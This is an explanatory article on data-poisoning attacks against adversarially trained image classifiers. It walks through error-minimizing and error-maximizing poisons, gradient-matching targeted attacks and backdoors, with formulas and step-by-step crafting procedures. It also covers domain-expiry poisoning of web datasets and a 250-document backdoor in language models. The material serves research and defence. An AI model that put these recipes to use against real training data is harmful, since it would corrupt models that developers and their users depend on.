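# Poisoning adversarial training: training-time attacks that make models vulnerable at test time

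## What does it mean to poison adversarial training?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. The model learns from a slightly altered version of each training example, chosen because the model currently handles it worst. Poisoning is tampering with the data or the procedure a model learns from. When an attacker poisons adversarial training, the developer trains the model to resist altered inputs, but it still fails, either on a single input the attacker picked in advance or on slightly altered inputs in general. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the size of an alteration is easy to define exactly, so the definitions here use images too.

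### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the classifier's error on an input x with correct label y. It is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all its confidence to y, and it grows as that confidence falls. Standard training goes through the labelled examples in small batches, adjusting θ slightly after each batch to lower the average loss.

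Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly at test time to make the model get it wrong. For CIFAR-10 images, the limit on the change is usually 8/255, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the standard budget. Each colour value may change by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget, because only the largest single change counts against it. A person normally sees the same picture.

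Changes of this size can reduce the accuracy of a model with no defence to zero. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests a face classifier with 95.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs. An attack with a budget of almost exactly 8/255 made it misclassify all 1,024 photographs it was tested on.

To find such changes, an attacker with a copy of the model computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small nudge makes the loss go up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget in that direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual tool, takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

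1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and sgn for the sign (plus or minus) of each entry, one round is

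$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

(The attacker is climbing the loss. The "descent" in the name refers to going down the negative of it.)

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for relying on it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were all similar, with no outliers. If much worse changes existed, gradient-based methods were unlikely to find them.

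### Adversarial training and how to score it

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes within the budget, and 𝔼 is an average over examples. The inner maximum is an attack that holds the model fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts θ so that the loss is low even after that change. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch and updates the model on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Adversarial training is slow because these steps add seven gradient computations to every update.

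Two scores describe the result. Natural accuracy (many papers call it clean accuracy) is the share of unaltered test inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% natural accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Robust accuracy against any one attack is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst possible attacker, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

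Later work mostly uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make scores comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 and found an average natural accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255. The most robust model had a natural accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best standard model had a natural accuracy of 99.5%, so even the most robust model gives up about six points of natural accuracy for its robustness. Robust accuracy also shouldn't be measured against 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small study of human labelling that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, since some of the altered images have become ambiguous.

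Robust accuracy can also drop without an attacker. In robust overfitting, it falls on test data when adversarial training goes on too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that it peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) and then declines substantially. Anyone who attributes a drop in robustness to poisoning has to rule out robust overfitting first.

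### Robust and non-robust features

Why a change too small to notice should flip a label at all is a separate puzzle, and one answer to it underlies much of the work on poisoning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

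$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Non-robust features predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse them. Standard training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so a model learns both robust and non-robust features. The inner maximization in adversarial training changes inputs so that non-robust features mislead the model, which discourages it from relying on them.

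Ilyas and colleagues supported this by changing the training data. In one experiment, they made small adversarial changes to each CIFAR-10 image so that a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image as that class. The new labels look wrong to people, who might see a frog labelled as a truck. Yet a model trained on this dataset classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see. In another experiment, they rebuilt the images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model used. Standard training on those images produced a model with a fair amount of robust accuracy. The changes to the images were large and were not meant as an attack, but they altered the trained model's robustness without any change to the training procedure. A poisoner also wants to alter robustness through the data,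 but to reduce it.

The account is incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters and involve no predictive pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes calling non-robust patterns "features", arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Poisoning probably requires only the weaker claim that models pick up on faint patterns in their training data, since an attacker can add such patterns.

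### Kinds of poisoning

Surveys of poisoning classify attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual goals are these:

- **Targeted poisoning** aims at an error on one chosen input and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour normal.
- **Untargeted poisoning** aims to lower accuracy, robustness or both over all inputs.
- **A backdoor** is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

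The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the training data and the model's architecture and settings, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. A poisoner without access to the victim's model usually trains a stand-in, here called the crafting model, computes the poison on it, and relies on the poison also working on the victim's model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also considers whether the attacker has the test input, which earlier work tended to leave unstated. This matters because a poison built around one photograph of a stop sign may not work on another photograph of one.

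What an attacker can do depends largely on whether they control the labels. If they do, the simplest poison is to flip some of them. Often they control only the inputs. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but the label comes from antivirus signatures. An attacker in that position can use a clean-label poison, which alters inputs but leaves every label correct, so a person checking the dataset would still find a frog labelled "frog". Error-minimizing noise is a clean-label poison that makes the correct label easier to predict.

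| Attack | Alters training data? | Alters test inputs? | Result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | An error on the altered input |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | An error on one chosen, unaltered input |
| Untargeted poisoning of accuracy | Yes | No | Many errors on ordinary inputs |
| Untargeted poisoning of robustness | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Ordinary inputs right, slightly altered ones wrong |
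| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | An error wherever the trigger appears |

NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The fourth row doesn't quite fit this claim. A poisoner can lower robust accuracy without changing any test inputs, but gains nothing until someone attacks the trained model. That attacker can use ordinary PGD and doesn't need a secret trigger.

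Two of these goals, causing an error on a single chosen input and reducing robustness in general, recur in research on adversarial training. Attacks with the second goal are called stability attacks, and they are the harder of the two to notice. NIST points out that poisoning that wrecks a model's accuracy usually shows up in routine performance monitoring. Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about outsourced training, where a customer who tests the delivered model on held-back data will reject it if its accuracy is poor. A model that has lost its robustness but kept its natural accuracy passes both checks, unless the developer also attacks it during testing.

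### How outsiders reach the data

All of this assumes that an attacker can alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) showed how to do this for datasets gathered from the web. Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used dataset. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets in the study, depending on the dataset. The captions are fixed in the list, so the attacker can change the images but not the text, which is close to the clean-label setting. An attacker can also poison Wikipedia snapshots, which are taken on a predictable schedule.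 A malicious edit made just before a snapshot ends up in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote the paper.

Users are another source of poisoned data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations and picked up offensive statements from the people talking to it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists third-party data vendors and federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and any of them may be malicious. A malicious participant can send corrupted model updates as well as corrupted data.

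How much data an attacker needs depends on the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They needed only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This does not show that 250 documents would be enough to attack robustness, which requires changing how a model treats inputs in general.

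### Three budgets

An experiment on poisoning adversarial training can have up to three limits on the size of a change, and papers often write all of them as ε. The poison budget is the largest change the poisoner may make to a training example. The training budget is the largest change adversarial training may make to an input when it searches for adversarial examples. The test budget is the largest change an attacker may make to a test input.

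Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as one optimization problem nested inside another: the attacker chooses the poison, knowing that the victim will then train on it. If the victim uses adversarial training, a third layer appears. With pᵢ for the poison added to example i,

$$\max_{\|p_i\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} G(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta,\, x_i + p_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

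G represents the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, it might be the model's confidence in a wrong label for the chosen input. In an attack on robustness, it is the average loss on test inputs after the worst change within the test budget. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for any network of realistic size, because evaluating a single candidate poison would require a complete run of adversarial training. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, and they differ largely in which shortcuts they choose.

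The effect of the test budget depends on the training budget. Mądry and colleagues found that their models performed at least as well at smaller test budgets as at the training budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget exceeded the training budget.

The size of the poison budget relative to the training budget also matters. Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the poisoner, with a budget of 8, raises it to 128. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 then searches from 120 to 136, which still includes the original value. With a budget of 4, it searches from 124 to 132, which no longer includes the original value.

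## Why was adversarial training expected to withstand poisoned data?

In 2021, researchers published several ways to poison a training set with changes too small to see. Models trained on the altered images often did little better than chance on unaltered ones. Adversarial training undid most of the damage, and a short proof helped explain why. But the proof is narrower than it first appears, and later attacks exploit cases it doesn't cover.

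### Noise that makes the label too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post photographs online that nobody could usefully train on. A model learns from an example mainly when it gets the example wrong. If a faint pattern in the image already gives the label away, the loss is close to zero, and the model has little reason to learn what the picture shows. Error-minimizing noise is a pattern of this kind. It comes from the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum turned into a minimum:

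$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|p\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} L(\theta, x+p, y)\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues computed it like this:

1. Train the crafting model on ten batches of images with their current noise.
2. Go through every image and adjust its noise with 20 steps of PGD, moving down the loss instead of up and staying within the poison budget.
3. Repeat until the crafting model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

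Poisoning every training image with a budget of 8/255 cut the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, from 94.8% to 19.9%. Noise computed on a ResNet-18 also worked against three other architectures. A simpler version, which added the same noise to every image in a class, lowered accuracy to 16.4%.

To lower accuracy much across all classes, the poison has to cover nearly all the training images. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the images clean, accuracy was 86.9%, against 84.3% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone. The model learned almost nothing from the poisoned images but still did well because of the clean ones. An attacker who controls one whole class can still lower accuracy on that class. After training with noise on all the bird images, the model misclassified almost all test birds but did about as well as before on the other classes.

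### Noise that makes the label too hard

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on clean data, froze it, and ran 250 steps of PGD on each training image to raise the model's loss on the correct label. They then released the altered images with their correct labels. This error-maximizing noise only has to fool one fixed model, so crafting it avoids the nested problem of predicting how a victim's training will turn out.

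At a poison budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 6.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, down from 94.6% and below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.5%, so the direction of the changes matters far more than their size. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack only cut accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%. A variant that pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class cut it to 1.5%.

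Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximizing noise, computed separately for each image with 20 PGD steps, and found that it hardly hurt the model. More steps make the poison stronger, but Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 16.5% with only 50, so the number of steps may not explain the whole disagreement. Fowl and colleagues also found that the version without a chosen wrong class is erratic, and they suspect that it sometimes pushes most images into a few classes.

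### Why adversarial examples work as poison

Suppose PGD alters a photograph of a dog until the crafting model classifies it as a cat. According to the non-robust features account, the altered image now contains faint patterns that are typical of cats. If the image is still labeled "dog", a new model trained on it learns to associate those patterns with dogs. When given a photograph of a real cat at test time, the new model detects the same patterns and classifies the cat as a dog.

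The main evidence that such patterns are real comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues relabelled altered images with the wrong class that a standard model assigned to them. In one version, they picked the new class at random, and a model trained on the result scored 63.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. In the other, the new class depended on the original one, so all frogs might be relabelled as trucks. A model could fit that dataset perfectly by learning to label anything that looks like a frog as a truck, but it would then fail on every ordinary test image. The model they trained on it scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though an equally reliable visible cue would have led it to the wrong class.

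Fowl and colleagues did the same with their own poison, keeping the altered images but replacing each correct label with the wrong one that the crafting model had assigned. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 79.0%. They also altered all the images of each class towards one other class and relabelled them as that class. When they then removed every photograph of a cat, the model still learned to recognise cats from the one class of images altered towards the cat class. The poisoned models also confused the classes that the attack had paired.

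Some adversarial examples don't contain patterns of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the relabelling experiment, and the trained models scored 62.0% and 33.4%. It then restricted the attack to changes that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Models trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance. A poisoner therefore needs changes that fool many models, and ordinary PGD mostly finds such changes at the usual perturbation budget.

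This gave a reason to try adversarial training, since it discourages a model from relying on patterns that small changes can reverse. Training on adversarial examples can ruin a model or protect it, depending on how the changes are computed. A poisoner computes them once, so the model can learn them as a fixed pattern, whereas adversarial training computes new ones against the current model at every update.

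It worked on both poisons. Adversarial training reached about 85% on the data with error-minimizing noise and 83.0% on the data with error-maximizing noise. None of the other defences that Fowl and colleagues tried, such as blurring the images or adding noise to the gradients, got above 25%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains the first result: error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on the noisy image itself, but PGD can push it back up, and the model again has something to learn. (The same paper describes noise built to survive adversarial training, one of the later attacks on accuracy.)

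### The containment argument

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gave a general argument for the defence. The argument assumes only that the labels are correct and that the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the one used for the poison.

1. The attacker replaces a clean image x with x + p, where p is within the poison budget.
2. Adversarial training looks for the worst change δ to x + p within the training budget.
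3. One of the changes it may choose is δ = −p, which gives back the clean image x.
4. The worst change is at least as bad as any particular one, so the worst-case loss around the poisoned image is at least the loss on the clean image.
5. This holds for every image, so it also holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta,\, x+p+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

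The left side is the natural loss on clean data, which the developer cares about but can't measure. Adversarial training on the poisoned data is meant to lower the right side. If the right side is low, the natural loss on clean data is low too. The developer doesn't need to know p, or even whether anyone has poisoned the data. The inequality holds for any model and any measure of loss, including the error rate.

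Tao and colleagues also used a toy model to show how the weights change. The model has two classes, +1 and −1. One robust feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and many weak features each average only η in that direction, with random noise added to every feature. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier weights each feature by its average and is right 92% of the time.

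An attacker with a poison budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01, much as error-maximizing noise does. The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives the weak features the wrong sign, and its accuracy on clean data is 50%, no better than chance. The attacker can also shift the averages up to 0.03, as error-minimizing noise does. The classifier then relies too much on the weak features, and its accuracy is 90%.

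In this model, adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 moves each average towards zero by 0.02 before using it as a weight, and drops any feature whose average reaches zero. After the first poison, it drops every feature except the robust one, and accuracy partly recovers, to 84%. After the second, it reduces 0.03 to 0.01, which is the right weight, and accuracy fully recovers, to 92%.

### The experiments

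Tao and colleagues tested five quick poisons of their own and one older, slower attack, which trains a separate network to generate the noise. These are natural accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255:

| Poison | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Noise from a generator network | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Towards a wrong class, separate for each image | 15.7% | 84.2% |
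| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| Towards the correct class, separate for each image | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Towards the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| Random pattern, one per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training stayed within about two and a half points of its own score on clean data in every row of the table. Training on images with random noise of the same size recovered almost nothing in most rows, so searching for the worst change is essential.

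The noise in the fifth row, from Tao and colleagues, is much weaker under standard training than the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues, which left only 19.9% accuracy. Tao and colleagues computed their noise on a finished model that classified clean images well, while Huang and colleagues kept retraining their model on the noise as they made it. That retraining probably makes the noise a stronger cue than the image itself.

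In the same row, adversarial training also gave unexpectedly higher natural accuracy with poisoned data than with clean data, 86.7% against 85.2%. A developer who checked only natural accuracy would have seen an improvement. But adversarial training usually gives up natural accuracy to gain robustness, so the increase could mean that the model had become less robust. The table doesn't include robust accuracy. In a separate experiment on photographs of house numbers, Tao and colleagues attacked the trained models and found that robust accuracy depended on the poison. They recommended further study.

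They also varied the training budget while keeping the poison budget at 0.5. Here they measured changes by their overall (ℓ2) size instead of the largest change to any one value. The best training budget was about 0.25 for the poisons computed separately for each image and about 0.4 for the non-random patterns applied to a whole class. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to prevent most of the damage from the random pattern. The condition in the proof is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and meeting it can slightly reduce accuracy.

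The kind of change that adversarial training allows matters as well as its size. In one artificial dataset, each image has a handwritten digit stacked on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both predict the label. Standard models rely only on the digit, so scrambling the digits cuts their accuracy to about 49%. The dataset resembles a poisoned set of photographs, with the digit as the noise. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training that let every pixel value change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 51.6%. Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, and got 91.2%. They could do this because they knew where the misleading cue was, which a developer with poisoned data usually doesn't know.

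### Where the argument stops

The inequality concerns clean test images only. If the poisoner has raised a colour value from 120 to 128, adversarial training with a budget of 8 reaches back to 120 but no lower. At test time, an attacker with the same budget can lower the original 120 to 112. The model may never have learned to handle it. So the proof gives no guarantee about robust accuracy, which is the reason most people use adversarial training in the first place. (Doubling the training budget would cover such inputs, and a later theorem builds on this.)

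An upper bound also helps only if training can make it small. A poisoner could choose changes that keep the worst-case loss high however long the developer trains, and the bound would then not rule out a high natural loss. Even if the loss becomes low on the training images, it may stay high on new ones, as it does in robust overfitting. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on the model generalizing, and leave analysing this to later work. PGD also only estimates the worst-case loss, so a low measured loss doesn't prove that the true one is low.

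The bound is loose even when adversarial training works well. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models typically keep a robust accuracy of about 50% at 8/255. If the figure on poisoned images is similar, the inequality guarantees a natural accuracy of only about 50%, far below the 83% to 87% in the table. The shift away from non-robust features most likely accounts for the rest. Huang and colleagues found a sign of this when they raised the poison budget to 24/255 and kept the training budget at 8/255. The guarantee no longer applied, yet accuracy fell only to 79%. The defence looked stronger in practice than in theory, at least against poisons designed for standard training. Poisons designed with adversarial training in mind are a harder test, and neither the proof nor these experiments settle how well the defence would withstand them.

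Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a model adversarially trained on 50,000 poisoned images reached 83.0% accuracy, while one given standard training on just 5,000 clean images reached 82.3%. A developer who can obtain a small trusted dataset may do as well with standard training on that. On ImageNet, they note, adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 47.9% even without poisoning.

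### Mislabelled poison

The containment argument also depends on correct labels. If the attacker can change labels, searching around the poisoned image may still find the original image, but with the wrong label. Granziol (2026) studied this case in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* using kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to each training example and serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks.

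The poison is a backdoor made of m nearly identical examples, all with the same wrong label y_t. At a test input containing the trigger, it shifts the model's output by

$$\Delta f = \frac{k_0\, y_t\, m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta\, m}.$$

Here k₀ is the similarity between the test input and the poison, k_ζ is the similarity of the poisoned examples to one another, n is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of the usual penalty on complicated solutions. The first few poisoned examples each add about the same amount. Once the number of poisoned examples, m, is much larger than nλ/k_ζ, adding more makes little difference.

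The defence in this analysis is a penalty, with strength κ, on the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. It is a relative of adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 budget ε, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2,$$

so adversarial training also penalises steep gradients, though without squaring them. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, so the results carry over to adversarial training only loosely.

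Granziol proves that the model's sensitivity to the trigger shrinks exponentially during training, as long as adjusting the parameters can still change the gradient in the trigger's direction. The proof covers only the penalty's effect on each update and leaves out the ordinary loss, which pulls the model towards fitting the poison. Granziol also shows that a larger κ always leaves the model able to fit fewer independent patterns and raises its error on the training data.

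The experiments with deep networks suggest this omission matters. With 2% of the training data poisoned and κ at 10,000, accuracy was 80.9% and the trigger worked 82.1% of the time. Raising κ to 100,000 cut the trigger's success to 6.6% and accuracy to 75.2%. Granziol then trained for five times as long at the higher setting. Accuracy recovered to 79.1%, but the trigger's success rose back to 70.7%. Much of the earlier protection may therefore have come from stopping before the network had learned the poison.

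## Can poisoned data make an adversarially trained model fail on one chosen input?

Tao and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average loss. A model can have a low average loss and still fail on the one image an attacker cares about, since one more mistake in a test set of 10,000 images raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Researchers have caused such failures in adversarially trained models, at least when the training budget is small, by adapting an attack on standard training called gradient matching.

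### Gradient matching

Suppose an attacker wants a future model to classify one photograph of a dog, the target, as a frog. The direct way is to add the photograph to the training data with the label "frog". Each training step on it would move the model's parameters in a direction that makes "frog" more likely for that photograph. But anyone checking the data would see a dog labelled as a frog.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to get similar parameter updates from correctly labelled images. They alter photographs of real frogs so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled dog would. The direction comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ. (PGD uses the gradient with respect to the image.) Write g_t for the gradient from the target x_t with the wrong label y_adv, and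 g_p for the average gradient from the m poisoned images:

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}), \qquad g_p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + p_i, y_i).$$

The attacker chooses the poison to minimize the cosine distance between them,

$$D(g_p, g_t) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_p, g_t\rangle}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_t\|},$$

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A training step of size α along −g_p changes the target's loss on the wrong label by about −α⟨g_t, g_p⟩. If the gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, a small enough step that teaches the model about frogs also makes "frog" more likely for the dog.

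The attack goes like this:

1. Train a crafting model on clean data and freeze it.
2. Pick some training images from the class that the model should wrongly predict.
3. Start from random changes within the poison budget and adjust them over 250 steps to reduce D. Crop, shift and flip the images at random along the way, since the victim will probably do the same during training.
4. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the poison with the lowest D.

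The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, while the victim starts from different random parameters and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack makes progress if the overall training gradient stays aligned with g_t throughout training, but they can't guarantee that it will. In their experiments, the average alignment stayed positive with the poison, whereas on clean data it became negative after the early part of training.

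When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned with a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 gave the target image the attacker's label in 90% of runs. Accuracy on the other test images changed by about 0.1 points. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with a budget of 8/255 worked 80% of the time.

### Why adversarial training blunts it

The attacker matches the gradient at the poisoned image x + p, but adversarial training computes the gradient at the worst-case version of that image, x + p + δ. The victim's parameters also differ from those of a crafting model built with standard training, because adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features.

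Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, tried the original attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The attack poisoned 4% of the data, four times the share in the experiment above, but never changed the model's label for the unmodified target in 40 runs. The training budget was 2/255 and the poison budget was 16/255, so adversarial training couldn't reach the clean images from the poisoned ones, and the containment argument can't explain the failure. The mismatch between the model used to craft the poison and the victim model is a better explanation.

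This explanation fits an earlier finding by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They studied a different defence, which was extremely effective against attackers who ignored it, because those attackers computed the wrong changes to the data. The researchers say that most changes to the training procedure, even a new learning rate, would have this effect. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker adapt, and the researchers found that attackers do this best by using the victim's defence when they retrain the model that crafts the poison.

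### The adapted attack

Zhang and colleagues do this for adversarial training. Their attacker knows the training data and the training budget, but not the victim's architecture or starting parameters. The attacker first trains a crafting model adversarially on clean data, with the same training budget as the victim. Ideally, the attacker would then match gradients at the worst-case version of each poisoned image. With θ_r for the parameters of this robust crafting model, that means

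$$\min_{\|p\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} D\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_r, x+p+\delta^*, y),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta_r, x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\Big), \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta_r, x+p+\delta, y).$$

This is slow because every adjustment to p requires a new search for δ*. The paper simplifies it in two steps, which involve three gradients: *a* at the worst-case version of the poisoned image, *b* at the target with the wrong label, and *c* at the poisoned image itself.

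The first step uses a triangle inequality, D(a, b) ≤ D(a, c) + D(c, b), so that the attacker can reduce the two terms on the right instead. The term D(c, b) is ordinary gradient matching. The term D(a, c) still involves the worst-case search, so the second step replaces it. If the loss at x + p is already as high as it gets nearby, adversarial training has nowhere worse to go, δ* is close to zero, and *a* and *c* are nearly the same. The attacker therefore just rewards a high loss on the poisoned image. This gives the objective the attack actually uses:

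$$\min_{\|p\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\ -\lambda L(\theta_r, x+p, y) + D\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_r, x+p, y),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta_r, x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\Big).$$

The weight λ is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes.

### Checking the simplification

The paper's printed formula for D is the cosine similarity, which is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. But its text describes aligning them in the same direction, so the intended D must be the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. The cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*. For example, if *a* and *b* are at right angles and *c* is halfway between them, D(a, b) is 1, but D(a, c) and D(c, b) are about 0.29 each and add up to about 0.59.

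The step is easy to repair. Schubert also shows that the cosine distance is half the squared ordinary distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Ordinary distances do obey the triangle inequality, and (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v², so

$$D(a,b) \le 2\left[D(a,c) + D(c,b)\right].$$

In the example, the right side is 1.17, which is above 1, as it should be. Doubling the sum makes the bound looser than the paper assumes, but it doesn't change which poison makes the sum smallest, so the attacker can still minimize the same two terms.

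The second step is harder to justify. The loss may be high at x + p and still rise steeply in some direction. Adversarial training would then move the image as far as its budget allows, to a point where the gradient could be quite different from the one at x + p. This may not matter much at a training budget of 2/255, but at 8/255 the image can move four times as far, so the approximation is likely to be worse.

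The loss term may also help because images that a model gets badly wrong tend to produce large gradients, which have more influence on each update. D doesn't measure a gradient's size. The comparison with the original attack doesn't separate these effects, because it changes both the crafting model and the objective.

### Two ways to count a success

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful in either of two cases. In the first, the trained model gives the unmodified target the attacker's label. This is targeted poisoning in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't need to change the input at test time. In the second, the model gives that label to an adversarial version of the target, perturbed within the budget used in adversarial training. Here the attacker must also change the input, so the poison only makes that input easier to attack.

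In principle, the second condition is never harder to meet than the first, since "altered by up to the budget" includes no alteration. The measured rates don't always follow this order. Zhang and colleagues produce the adversarial version by raising the model's loss on the correct label, without steering towards the attacker's chosen label. If the model already gives the target the chosen label, this can push it into a third class. An attacker who steered towards the chosen label would probably do better than the reported rates.

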